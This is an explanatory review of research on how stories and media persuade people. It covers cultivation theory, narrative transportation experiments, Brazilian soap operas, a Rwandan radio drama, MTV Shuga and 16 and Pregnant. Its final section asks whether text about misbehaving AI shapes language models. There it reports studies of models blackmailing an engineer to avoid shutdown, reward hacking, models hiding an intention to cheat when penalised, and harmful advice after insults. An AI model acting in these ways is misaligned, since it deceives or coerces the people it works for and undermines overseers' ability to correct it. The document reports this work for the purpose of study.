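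The experiment does not refute cultivation theory. The chatbot argued about a single policy, and only when it came up, whereas a heavy viewer may see several violent acts every evening for decades. Opinions on economic policy may also be harder to shift than impressions of how common crime is. A correlation of 0.1 corresponds to a d of about 0.2, and a change of 0.034 every eight weeks would add up to that in about 47 weeks if none of it faded. Cultivation theory depends on such accumulation, and eight weeks is too short to show whether it would happen.

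## Stories and fiction as persuasion

Narrative transportation is absorption in a story, or what people call being lost in a book. Psychologists who study it think it makes a story's message more persuasive. Most of their experiments use one story that takes a few minutes to read, whereas cultivation researchers study the cumulative effect of years of television viewing. In separate work, economists and political scientists have studied soap operas and radio dramas that ran for months or years, and have measured births, HIV tests and other behaviour.

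People have long credited fiction with political power. Harriet Beecher Stowe's anti-slavery novel *Uncle Tom's Cabin* seems to have changed many readers' views, and some writers think it helped bring on the American Civil War. Such anecdotes don't show how much a book changed its readers' opinions and how much it attracted people who already held them.

### A murder at a shopping mall

In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) gave students a nine-page story called "Murder at the Mall", in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl named Katie to death while she is shopping with her older sister. The story came from a bestselling book about how people die. Its author was describing the physiology of death and made no argument about crime or mental illness.

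The students then answered questions about beliefs the story might have influenced, such as how often stabbings happen and whether psychiatric patients should be free to go out unsupervised. They also completed a 15-item Transportation Scale, which asked, for example, whether their minds had wandered and how vividly they had pictured Katie. Each item was scored from 1 to 7, so totals could range from 15 to 105.

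In the first experiment, with 97 students, those who scored above the median thought violence more likely than those who scored below it, by about 0.4 standard deviations. They also tended to favour tighter restrictions on psychiatric patients, but that difference was not quite statistically significant. In a larger experiment with 274 students, the difference was about 0.3 standard deviations for violence and 0.16 for restrictions on psychiatric patients, and the latter was again not significant.

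These are correlations, because the researchers measured how absorbed each student was rather than controlling it. Someone who already thinks shopping malls are dangerous may find the story more gripping. Green and Brock checked this with 50 students whose beliefs they had recorded five to nine weeks earlier, and those beliefs did not significantly predict absorption. With so few students, however, even a correlation of 0.25 would not have been significant. People who are easily moved, or keen to give the answers a researcher seems to want, might also score highly on both questionnaires.

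### Trying to assign absorption

To show that absorption changes beliefs, researchers need to make some readers more absorbed than others. Green and Brock first tried giving different instructions. They told some students to imagine themselves as the sister and others to look for words that a nine- or ten-year-old would not understand. The instructions hardly affected absorption, and several students in the second group said they had got caught up in the story and forgotten to look for the words.

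The fourth experiment used a less gripping story, about a boy and his dog who are starving on an ice floe but do not harm each other. This time the instructions worked:

| What students did | Average absorption | Agreement with values such as loyalty (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Read the story normally | 63.8 | 4.86 |
| Read it while looking for difficult words | 59.0 | 4.65 |
| Read an unrelated story or none | – | 4.50 |

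The two groups of readers differed in agreement by about 0.34 standard deviations. But the students who looked for difficult words also remembered slightly less of the plot. The difference in beliefs was no longer significant after adjusting for recall scores, though it remained significant after adjusting for a different measure of comprehension. The experiment is good evidence that stories persuade people more when they read attentively, but weaker evidence that absorption is the reason.

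### Whether it matters that a story is made up

Green and Brock told some students that the story was true and others that it was fiction. In one experiment, they told a third group that it was a doctor's dream. On average, the groups were about equally absorbed in the story, and their beliefs seldom differed.

In the first experiment, a third of the students could not say afterwards which label they had seen, so the labels may not have registered. In the fourth, the researchers had students mark the correct label before reading. Only 11 of 165 later got it wrong, and the label still made no significant difference.

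This shows that calling a story fiction does not stop it from influencing people, though the label may still affect how much it influences them. With about 80 readers for each label, the fourth experiment had only about a one in four chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the labels. In the second experiment, students who remembered being told that the murder was real agreed with the story more on two of the four sets of beliefs.

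People also come to believe claims in fiction that have nothing to do with the plot. In experiments that Deborah Prentice, Richard Gerrig and Daniel Bailis published in 1997, students became more willing to accept unsupported statements that characters made in conversation, even plainly false ones. The effect appeared only when the story was set at another university, perhaps because students read stories about their own more critically. *Fictional narratives change beliefs* reports three exact replications. Students again accepted the characters' statements, but the story's setting made no reliable difference.

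### How a story could persuade

One proposed explanation for why stories persuade is that absorbed readers argue back less. Some psychologists believe that people briefly accept a statement to understand it and must make a separate effort to reject it. A reader who wants to know what happens next has little reason to stop and make that effort. In Green and Brock's second experiment, students went back over the murder story and circled anything that seemed false. The more absorbed half circled four passages on average, and the other half circled more than ten. This fits the explanation, but some readers may have been less absorbed because they found the story implausible from the start.

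Vivid imagery might also make a story feel like the reader's own experience. Students who misremembered the label on the murder story most often recalled the fictional version as true. Green and Brock suggest that clear mental pictures of the mall resembled memories of real events.

Readers may also adopt the views of characters they like or identify with. Absorbed readers did like Katie and her sister more, but this statistically accounted for the link between absorption and only one of the four sets of beliefs. Appel and Mara (2013) tested this more directly by varying a character. They gave 96 people in Austria either an unrelated story or one in which the director of an environmental organisation explains how to save fuel when driving. The director is sincere in one version, while in another he gives the same advice but drives a huge sport utility vehicle and cares only about appearances.

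Among car owners, reading about the sincere director raised intentions to drive economically by about 0.7 standard deviations compared with reading the unrelated story, while reading about the hypocrite did not raise them at all. Each group had only about 16 car owners, so the estimate is very rough. Three weeks later, car owners who had read about the sincere director did not report driving significantly more economically than the others, but a third of the original participants had dropped out by then.

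The mechanisms may also differ between audiences. Winett and Niederdeppe (2021) used identical messages and measures with a national sample of American adults, a sample of state legislators and people recruited online. The effects on absorption and counter-arguing varied substantially across the three groups.

### The average effect

*The extended transportation-imagery model* (2014), by Tom van Laer and colleagues, pooled 132 effect sizes from 76 published and unpublished articles. Later researchers cite it as evidence that transportation, or absorption in a story, is a robust mechanism of persuasion. However, pooling correlations does not show causation, and most researchers still measure absorption with a questionnaire after people finish reading.

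Whether stories persuade is easier to test than why they do, because researchers can randomly assign people to receive a story or not. A meta-analysis by Braddock and Dillard (2016) found average correlations between exposure to a story and agreement with it of 0.17 for beliefs and 0.19 for attitudes, equivalent to a d of 0.3 to 0.4. The correlation for behaviour was 0.23, but it came from only five studies.

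Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, pooled 77 randomised comparisons involving films, television and radio, with more than 24,000 participants. Some of the programmes aimed to educate and others only to entertain, and the two kinds had almost the same average effect. Except in the last row, the table compares people who saw or heard a story with people who got an unrelated message or none:

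| Results included | Average effect (standard deviations) | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 0.24 | 0.14 to 0.33 |
| Attitudes | 0.28 | 0.15 to 0.40 |
| Behaviour | 0.21 | 0.01 to 0.41 |
| Perceived social norms | 0.06 | −0.19 to 0.30 |
| Laboratory experiments | 0.32 | 0.19 to 0.46 |
| Field experiments | 0.11 | −0.08 to 0.30 |
| Story compared with a factual message of similar content | 0.23 | −0.13 to 0.60 |

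The overall average may be somewhat too high because, when it was unclear which way a story should push people, the team recorded the size of the effect and ignored its direction, which can only raise the average. However, small studies did not find larger effects than big ones, so there was no obvious sign of publication bias.

The gap between laboratory and field results matters more. The average effect in the field is about a third of the laboratory average, and its interval includes zero. Laboratory participants have to sit through the story and then answer questions about its subject, while people at home can talk over it or turn it off.

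The last row also weakens the idea that stories are especially persuasive. Plain information persuades people too, and the data do not clearly show that a story adds anything. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* combined 25 studies and found an average correlation of only 0.06, or a d of about 0.13. Stories might still reach people whom a lecture would not, because participants usually enjoy them more, but none of the experiments Rahmani and colleagues collected both compared a story with plain information and let people choose whether to watch.

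### Whether the effect grows with time

Most persuasion fades over time, but Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, argued that the effect of fiction can grow. Readers may at first discount what they learn from a story because they know it is invented. If they later forget the source but remember the information, they may come to believe it more. Psychologists call this delayed increase a sleeper effect.

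In the experiment, 58 people in Cologne read a 19-page story about a student's kidnapping, in which characters make factual claims. Half of the claims were false, such as the claim that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. Another 23 people read an unrelated story. On a nine-point scale, the false claims reduced belief in the truth by 0.34 points among participants who gave their opinions straight away and by 0.61 points among those who gave them two weeks later.

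The difference between those figures is 0.27 points, with a standard error of about 0.18, so by itself it could easily be due to chance. The published result is statistically significant because it compares the effects of false and true statements, and readers of the true statements happened to give slightly more accurate answers in the delayed group. Different people answered at each time, so the experiment did not track how any one person's belief changed.

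A second team found a similar pattern with a television drama that contained a false claim about EpiPens, the injectors for severe allergic reactions. Viewers were more likely to accept the claim two weeks after the programme than immediately after it, according to Pacific Standard's *Misinformation in TV Drama Can Gain Credibility*.

Larger collections of evidence do not show that stories generally become more persuasive over time. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) covers 14 experiments that compared the effects of a story and a non-narrative message both immediately and later. The story's advantage was 0.14 standard deviations at first and 0.16 later, a difference that could easily be due to chance. How absorbed people were in the story statistically explained a little of the immediate advantage and none of the later one.

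A steady advantage does not mean that the story's effect lasted, because both kinds of message could fade at the same speed. Oschatz and Marker also found that the advantage was smaller by 0.002 for each day that had passed. They describe this as close to zero, but over 60 days it comes to 0.12, most of the average advantage.

Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.27 immediately after a story and 0.20 in studies that measured it between a week and two years later. In almost every study that measured the effect at both times, it declined. Stories can therefore influence people for weeks or months, but there is little reason to expect the influence to grow.

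### Literary fiction and reading minds

*Reading Literary Fiction Improves Theory of Mind* (2013), by David Comer Kidd and Emanuele Castano, reports five experiments on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel. Participants who read a short piece of literary fiction did better on tests of this ability than those who read popular fiction, non-fiction or nothing. In one test, participants looked at photographs of people's eyes and chose which of four words best described what each person was feeling.

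The idea that reading a few pages of literary fiction can make someone more perceptive received wide publicity, but it has not held up well. Maria Eugenia Panero and colleagues combined data from three research groups, with 792 participants, and found no advantage for literary fiction on the eyes test. The Social Sciences Replication Project also failed to reproduce Kidd and Castano's original finding, one of eight that it could not reproduce. Kidd and Castano objected that some of Panero's participants had spent too little time on the texts to have read them properly.

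Panero's team did find that people who recognised more authors' names, a rough measure of lifetime reading, scored higher on the eyes test. Years of reading might improve scores, but perceptive people may also enjoy novels more. David Dodell-Feder and Diana Tamir's 2018 meta-analysis of 14 studies estimated that assigned fiction reading improved social abilities by about 0.15 standard deviations on average. Assigned reading may therefore have a small benefit, but much less than the original experiments suggested.

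### Soap operas and births in Brazil

In 1960 the average Brazilian woman had about six children, and by 2000 she had just over two. Over the same period, the television network Rede Globo spread across the country, and tens of millions of people watched its evening soap operas, called *novelas*. Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea examined 115 novelas for *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2012). Among the main female characters aged 50 or under, 72 per cent had no children and 21 per cent had one.

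Because Globo's signal reached different areas in different years, La Ferrara and colleagues could use census records to compare births in each area before and after the signal arrived with births in areas that did not yet have it. In areas with the signal, a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year was about half a percentage point lower, a fall of roughly 5 per cent. The effect was larger among poorer women. It was also larger among women in the middle and later childbearing years, which suggests that women were stopping earlier and not just postponing their first child.

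Births did not begin to fall faster before Globo's signal arrived, which makes it less likely that the network expanded first into places that were modernising anyway. The channel also carried news and advertisements, which might have mattered more than the *novelas*, but several details connect the fall to the *novelas*. Parents in areas with the signal were much more likely to name babies after that year's characters, and the effect on births was stronger for women close in age to the heroines. A rival network that relied on imported programmes had no such effect.

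The study is strong evidence that Globo's arrival reduced births, and fairly strong evidence that the soap operas were part of the reason. But the soap operas were a minor cause of the national decline. The average fell from 4.4 children in 1980 to 2.9 in 1991, and a 5 per cent reduction would have lowered the 1980 figure only to about 4.2.

### A radio drama in Rwanda

Radio broadcasts encouraged the killing during the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Ten years later, a Dutch organisation launched a radio drama, *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn"), about two fictional communities in conflict. Some characters fall in love with someone from the other community or speak out against leaders who call for violence.

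The psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck tested it in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (2009). She paired 14 communities, including two prisons, and randomly chose one from each pair to hear the drama. The other heard a drama about health. Every month for a year, about 40 adults in each community gathered to listen to the latest episodes.

The reconciliation drama changed what listeners thought was normal or expected in their community, including marriage between groups and open disagreement, but did little to change their personal beliefs, for example about the causes of violence. It also changed their behaviour. At the end of the study, the researchers gave each group a stereo and a set of cassettes to share. Groups that had heard the health drama tended to hand them to a local official, while those that had heard *Musekeweya* argued more about what to do and more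 often decided to look after them together.

However, Paluck assigned the programme to whole communities, and there were only seven pairs. Even if all seven had differed in the same direction, the probability of that happening by chance would be 2 in 128, or about 1.6 per cent, and one or two exceptions would make the result unconvincing. Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect on norms near zero, but they had only eight studies, and the interval is wide enough to include a useful effect.

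### MTV Shuga in Nigeria

*MTV Shuga* is a television drama about young Africans, with storylines about HIV. In *The Entertaining Way to Behavioral Change* (2019), Abhijit Banerjee, Eliana La Ferrara and Victor Orozco-Olvera tested it with some 5,000 people aged 18 to 25 at about 80 screening centres in Nigerian cities. Randomly chosen centres showed eight episodes of *Shuga*, about three hours in all, and the others showed a drama with no educational message.

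Eight months later, *Shuga* viewers knew more about HIV than the comparison group and were twice as likely to have been tested for it, although only a few per cent of either group had been. Chlamydia was roughly half as common among the women who watched. Testing records and laboratory results are much harder to influence than questionnaire answers, so this is some of the best evidence that a drama can change behaviour. Effects were stronger in viewers who said they were more involved in the story, but the researchers had not assigned involvement, so it may not have caused the difference.

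### The dispute over 16 and Pregnant

In June 2009, MTV launched *16 and Pregnant* in the United States, a reality series that follows teenagers through pregnancy and the first months with a baby. Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine estimated in *Media Influences on Social Outcomes* (2015) that the show reduced teenage births by 4.3 per cent over the next 18 months, about a quarter of the total fall in that period. Internet searches and tweets about birth control also increased when episodes aired.

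Like *13 Reasons Why*, the series became available everywhere at once, so Kearney and Levine could not compare regions with and without it. Instead, they compared areas where MTV had already been popular with areas where it had not. This works only if teenage births would have followed the same trend in both without the series. If, for example, births were already falling by 5 per cent a year where MTV was popular and by 3 per cent elsewhere, the gap would have kept widening after June 2009 even without the series.

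David Jaeger, Theodore Joyce and Robert Kaestner argued in *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions* (2018) that something like this had happened. The estimated effect disappeared when they allowed trends to differ by an area's ethnic make-up or by its unemployment rate before the series began. When they extended the data back, they also found an apparent effect of *16 and Pregnant* years before it existed.

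Kearney and Levine replied that trends had been parallel from 2005 to 2010, the years they studied, and that one misleading result from an earlier period did not explain why births fell faster just when the series began. The critics are more convincing, because an estimate that depends so heavily on which trends it allows for cannot establish cause. The series may well have made teenagers think about contraception, but its effect on births is unknown.

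### Why long serials might change behaviour

These studies don't show that long serials change behaviour more than single passages do, because they measured different things. Kidd and Castano measured an ability, which a few minutes' reading is unlikely to improve, whereas *Shuga* encouraged viewers to take a test that was available nearby. The Brazilian effect is also tiny by laboratory standards. If about one woman in ten gives birth each year, a fall of half a percentage point is a standardised effect (d) of less than 0.02. An experiment would need more than 50,000 women in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. Researchers could detect it in Brazil because the census covers millions of people, and it matters because it recurs every year.

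Repetition is the most obvious advantage of a serial, but none of these studies randomly varied the number of episodes. Three hours of *Shuga* were enough to have an effect, and less may be needed. In a programme of film screenings across 112 Ugandan villages, Donald Green, Anna Wilke and Jasper Cooper added short videos about violence against women to the screenings in randomly chosen villages. Months later, attitudes that excused such violence had not changed, but women were more willing to report it and fewer households had experienced it.

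The evidence on familiar characters is indirect. The match in age between Brazilian viewers and the heroines suggests that similarity to a character matters, and Appel and Mara's small experiment suggests that trust in a character does too. Neither shows how much following a character for months adds. Writers of educational serials also let characters prosper or suffer from their choices, an idea from Bandura's work on observational learning. None of the field studies here tested this by showing two audiences the same drama with different consequences.

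Results conflict on whether a drama persuades people more when they share it with others. In Mexico, Eric Arias compared people who heard a radio drama about violence against women in private with people who heard it in public, where they knew their neighbours were listening too. Only the public broadcast increased rejection of the violence. In the *Shuga* trial, some viewers also saw clips about other young people's attitudes and some watched with friends, but neither addition made a significant difference. Knowing that others have heard the same message may matter when a drama challenges a custom, but not when it gives people new information.

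Talking about a drama can also backfire. In the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, Paluck paired a radio drama about conflict with a talk show that encouraged listeners to discuss it, and broadcast the talk show only in randomly chosen areas. People in those areas discussed the drama more, but they also became less tolerant than those who heard the drama alone, and less willing to help members of groups they disliked.

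## Whether the human findings apply to language models

Developers train language models on large amounts of fiction. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) cites Alex Reisner's analysis of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA model, which found that about a third were fiction. Training text also includes essays, news reports and research papers about AI, and many of these describe systems that deceive people or resist being switched off.

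In a 2025 essay, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner discussed self-fulfilling misalignment, the hypothesis that such text makes models behave harmfully. A model is misaligned if it acts against what its developers and users want. Some writers explicitly compare this to psychology. One writer, in an apparently satirical forum post, points out that science fiction described AIs lying and resisting shutdown long before any real system did so. The writer cites research on self-fulfilling stereotypes and proposes destroying all research on AI alignment so that models cannot learn from it.

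### How a model learns from text

In pretraining, a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the tokens that came next a little more probable. The result is a base model, which can plausibly continue almost any text, such as a recipe or a scene in which a robot lies to its owner.

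Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on example conversations, then use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Many developers also add a stage between pretraining and post-training, called midtraining, in which the model predicts a smaller body of carefully chosen text.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) summarises the persona selection model, a theory that a language model learns many characters in pretraining, and that post-training brings out one of them and refines it as the assistant. If this is right, text about AI could make some characters more probable than others.

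### Comparing the mechanisms

Stereotype threat is a poor guide to how this might happen. It is supposed to affect people during a test, by making them worry and taking up their working memory, whereas pretraining changes a model's weights, which affects every later conversation. Large replications have also found almost no effect on women's mathematics scores, so stereotype threat would be weak evidence even if the two mechanisms were alike.

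Merton's mechanism works only if other people act on the belief, but a story in a training set can affect a model without anyone treating the model differently. A loop like Merton's could form if engineers expected a model to cheat and punished it in a way that taught it to hide its cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, cites a similar case, in which researchers penalised models whose written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong training, the models kept cheating but stopped revealing the intention. But this came from how the researchers trained the models, and could have happened even if no training text had mentioned dishonest AI.

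A novelist who invents a murderous robot usually holds no false belief about real robots, so the novel does not meet Biggs's first condition for a self-fulfilling prophecy. "Self-fulfilling" is therefore a loose description. Biggs's causal test still applies, since we can ask whether a model would have behaved better if the text about AI had been different and nothing else had changed.

People have a history before a court labels them criminals, but a base model has no behaviour from before its training, so text about AI is more like an upbringing than a conviction. Researchers can also train otherwise identical models on different text, which is like assigning labels at random. However, some text about AI accurately reports what earlier models did, and a new model may resemble those reports because its developers used similar training methods, rather than because it was trained on the reports.

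Behavioural priming has a rough counterpart in prompts, the text a user or developer gives a model to respond to. A model is designed to choose its next words based on the words before them, so a prompt can clearly change what it does. But a prompt's influence lasts only while its text is in the model's input, whereas training on a text affects conversations that never mention it.

Of the human effects, imitation is the closest match to how language models learn, because pretraining directly rewards a model for predicting what a described character does next. If a robot in a story disables its off switch, training makes that continuation more probable in similar stories. But a model can learn the behaviour without the assistant performing it, just as the children could reproduce an attack they had not copied. A base model also learns from a huge number of characters who behave in incompatible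 ways, and the context determines which one it continues.

Cultivation resembles the way a model learns base rates, or how often things happen in its training text. Suppose AI characters deceive somebody in 70 per cent of the passages where they get the chance. If a model gives deception a probability of q, its average penalty in training is

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q),

which is smallest when q is 0.7. Training therefore pushes the model's expectations towards the frequencies in the text. Among television viewers, by contrast, the correlation between viewing and beliefs is only about 0.1, and its cause is disputed.

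Expectations also affect behaviour more directly in a base model than in a person. Someone who overestimates crime must still decide whether to stay at home. A base model writes an AI character's lines by predicting them, so if it gives deception a high probability, it will often produce deception. Post-training is supposed to change this.

### Starting odds and later evidence

Post-training could outweigh the original text. If 70 per cent of AI characters in that text deceive, for example, the starting odds that the assistant is a deceptive character are 7 to 3. If the behaviour that developers reward in post-training is 100 times more likely from an honest character than from a deceptive one, the odds become 7 to 300, and the probability of a deceptive character falls to 7/307, or about 2 per cent.

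It may not take much evidence to get there. If an honest character always gives the rewarded answer and a deceptive one gives it half the time, seven independent answers make honesty 128 times likelier. But the evidence could also be much weaker:

| How much likelier the evidence is under honesty | Chance of deception if 70% of AI characters deceive | Chance of deception if 30% do |
|---|---|---|
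| Equally likely | 70% | 30% |
| 10 times | 19% | 4% |
| 100 times | 2.3% | 0.4% |

The text matters most where post-training provides little evidence. For example, a character that deceives people only when it expects to get away with it might always answer honestly in training. Those answers would not distinguish it from an honest character, so the odds would stay at 7 to 3.

The calculation also leaves a lot out. A model does not have to settle on one of two fixed characters, and it may behave honestly in conversation but not when operating a computer. Reinforcement learning can produce behaviour that no character in the text displayed. Some training text has more influence than the rest, and an assistant may take after human characters as well as fictional robots. The figures of 70 per cent and 100 are invented, so the result of 2 per cent is not an estimate of how likely a real assistant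 is to deceive.

### A direct test

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test of the hypothesis. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters, changing only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text from which they had removed most discussion of AI, using a list of terms. Two more had the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, written by other models, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. One model's synthetic documents showed AI behaving badly, and the other's showed it behaving well.

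The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with two possible actions. In one situation, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' stated goals or to the assistant's own. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers had generated documents about similar situations, typically nearly 3,000 of each kind per question. They generated none for the other 1,503, which came from textbook material.

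| Training text | Harmful choices, questions with matching documents | Harmful choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect, even on questions with no matching documents. The documents about badly behaved AI added 6 percentage points on questions with matching documents and nothing on the others. A model choosing at random would score 50 per cent, so even after training on billions of tokens about misbehaving AI, the model had no clear preference for the harmful action.

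The better evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment is that removing ordinary discussion of AI from the pretraining data lowered harmful choices by 14 points on the matching questions and 18 on the others. But the researchers removed neutral and favourable discussion as well as stories of evil machines. They flagged more than 9 per cent of the data and replaced it by repeating some of the remaining text. The comparison therefore shows that the removed text as a whole made a difference, but not that the stories of evil machines were the reason.

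Tice and colleagues trained each main version only once because of the cost. Their error bars show how much the scores varied with the wording of the questions, not how much they would vary if the researchers retrained the same model. This matters little for a fall from 45 to 9 per cent, but a rise of 6 points might be partly due to differences between training runs.

All four models then went through the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the harmful action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on examples of good behaviour. This gap of 25 points was down from 36 before post-training. The model trained on examples of bad behaviour ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text, possibly because post-training can more easily remove bad behaviour from a model that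 has learned a clear representation of it. But when the researchers added the harmful documents near the end of pretraining instead of throughout, some of the harm remained after post-training.

### The AI Futures Project's objection

The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that ordinary text about AI is unlikely to matter much in practice. The organisation had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI secretly works against its developers, and some readers objected that such stories could cause the behaviour they warn about. Tice and colleagues later used a passage from *AI 2027* to write their question about designing a successor.

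The main argument against applying the human findings to language models is that post-training influences them more than pretraining does. Anthropic's assistant Claude mostly behaves like the helpful character its developers trained, not like the Terminator. It also seems to share its developers' interest in animal rights, although most people who write on the internet care less about it. The AI Futures Project expects the influence of pretraining to shrink further as companies devote a growing share of their computing power to reinforcement learning.

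Its second argument concerns salience, or how prominent the text is in training. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Hu and colleagues trained a model on invented documents stating that Claude often engages in reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to get a high score. This gave the model a label without anyone else treating it differently, which is close to an experiment that criminologists cannot perform on teenagers. The model cheated more than one trained on documents saying that Claude never cheats. But the researchers had added the documents after pretraining, which made them far more prominent than scattered stories on the internet. The cheating also fell steeply after any post-training that addressed the model's behaviour, although a slight increase remained in one condition.

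The AI Futures Project adds that one more story is "a drop in the ocean". The amount of text used in the direct test supports this. Tice and colleagues added about 5 billion tokens of synthetic text in pretraining, equivalent to nearly 40,000 novels of 100,000 words each. Someone who writes a single essay about dangerous AI therefore has little reason to worry about its effect on a model's pretraining.

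The direct test only partly answers the other objections. It shows that documents mixed into pretraining can affect behaviour without the prominence of a separate training stage. But these documents were still unusually concentrated, with thousands about each situation. The benefit of good examples survived post-training, which contradicts the idea that later training removes whatever came before. The harm from bad examples mixed in throughout did not survive, as the AI Futures Project would expect. Tice and colleagues also used a fairly simple form of post-training without reinforcement learning, so they could not test the project's strongest argument.

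A reader commented on the post that post-training covers only some situations, and that in an unfamiliar one a model may fall back on characters it learned in pretraining. In the calculation above, the evidence would be weak in those situations, so the starting odds would matter again.

### Attempts to extend the result

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a test of the same documents on a larger model, about the size of o4-mini, with much more reinforcement learning. One version of the model trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason through mathematics and programming problems. The researchers left out safety training so that it could not mask the effect of the documents.

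On the multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, the models still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller and tended to fade with reasoning training. The models trained on the two sets of documents performed similarly on five of seven broader tests of conversation. On one of the other two, which measured concern for human well-being, the model trained on bad examples did better. In the final tests, the models acted as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools, and the three averages did not differ significantly.

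In conversation, models trained on either set of documents behaved as well as the untreated model or better. OpenAI suggests that any discussion of alignment may make the subject more prominent, whether the AI in the story behaves well or badly. This is consistent with the result from Tice and colleagues, whose model trained on bad examples unexpectedly improved after post-training. Simple imitation does not explain these results well, because stories about good and bad behaviour should then have opposite effects.

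Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined how easily later training can override a motive learned from documents. They invented a job in which a model assigns ships to trade routes, and trained the model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules. Then they gave it 8,192 examples in which following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew led to the same decision. When the two motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. But if 164 of the examples (2 per cent) showed a dispatcher choosing profit over the charter, the figure fell to 13 per cent.

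Both versions of the model could still recite the charter, and they endorsed it about equally often in conversation. This resembles Bandura's distinction between learning and performing, because the model had learned the rules but no longer applied them. Asking a model about its values may therefore reveal little about what it will do.

Reinforcement learning also weakened the motive. In a different model, training on the charter increased charter-following by 34 per cent compared with a control model if the next stage was training on supervised examples, but by only 8 per cent if it was reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

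Rules that appeared in the documents but not in the later examples had a weaker effect. One model followed two such rules 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent without the documents. Another improved only from 26 to 37 per cent. The gains were smaller still when the documents described the rules without showing anyone following them.

Models that learn to cheat on programming tasks (reward hacking) sometimes become misaligned more broadly, perhaps because they associate cheating with being bad. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to prevent this by training models on documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. The models then spoke of it more favourably, but they still became broadly misaligned when they learned to cheat. Telling models that cheating was acceptable while they were learning to cheat did prevent the broader misalignment.

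That result conflicts with earlier work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), they eliminated the broader misalignment by using documents to break the association between cheating and bad behaviour. Jose and Stastny explain their own failure by saying that documents can predictably add a new association but do not easily override an old one. If they are right, documents may be less effective against ideas that recur throughout the training text than experiments with invented charters suggest.

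Some results are positive. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing different specifications of how they should behave, then trained them all on the same examples of good conduct. The models could come to hold different values depending on which specification their documents had discussed. Baines and colleagues found the same kind of effect when their examples were ambiguous. Documents seem to matter most when later training leaves open why the model should behave as it does.

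### Stories, reasons and resemblance

The most practical evidence comes from Anthropic's attempts to stop Claude from blackmailing people in tests. In one fictional scenario, the model reads company emails showing that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and other models sometimes threatened to reveal the affair.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, now think this happened mainly because safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations and included almost no tool use. They suggest that the model, in an unfamiliar situation, treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits their explanation, because a different name should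 weaken the link to the character Anthropic had trained.

The researchers tried to change those expectations by training models on stories in which an AI acts according to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The stories were clearly fictional and did not focus on blackmail. Training on them together with other documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The improvement from the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning. Green and Brock's readers also responded about equally to a story whether or not they knew it was fiction, though a model's training involves nothing like the readers' absorption in the story.

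Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to misbehave in situations much like the tests, but its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When more of the examples included the assistant's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well, even though the assistant faced no temptation itself.

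These results do not directly contradict OpenAI's. Anthropic used documents about a specific character and its reasons, then reinforcement learning aimed at preventing harm. OpenAI used general stories about AIs facing choices, then reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming. Either difference could explain why the benefits lasted in one case and not the other, but no experiment has varied them separately.

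Stories can affect a model's behaviour even if they don't mention AI. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was trained on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, the adviser responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. After training, the model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations in which the user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9 per cent of conversations with rude users.

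Models also copied some characters more than others. When helpful characters had one odd habit and dismissive characters had another, the assistant mostly picked up the helpful characters' habit. When a prompt made the assistant unhelpful, it tended to copy the dismissive characters instead. This resembles the idea that people learn most readily from those similar to themselves. But while people may do this because they identify with a character, a language model may represent similar characters in similar ways, so that training on one changes the others.

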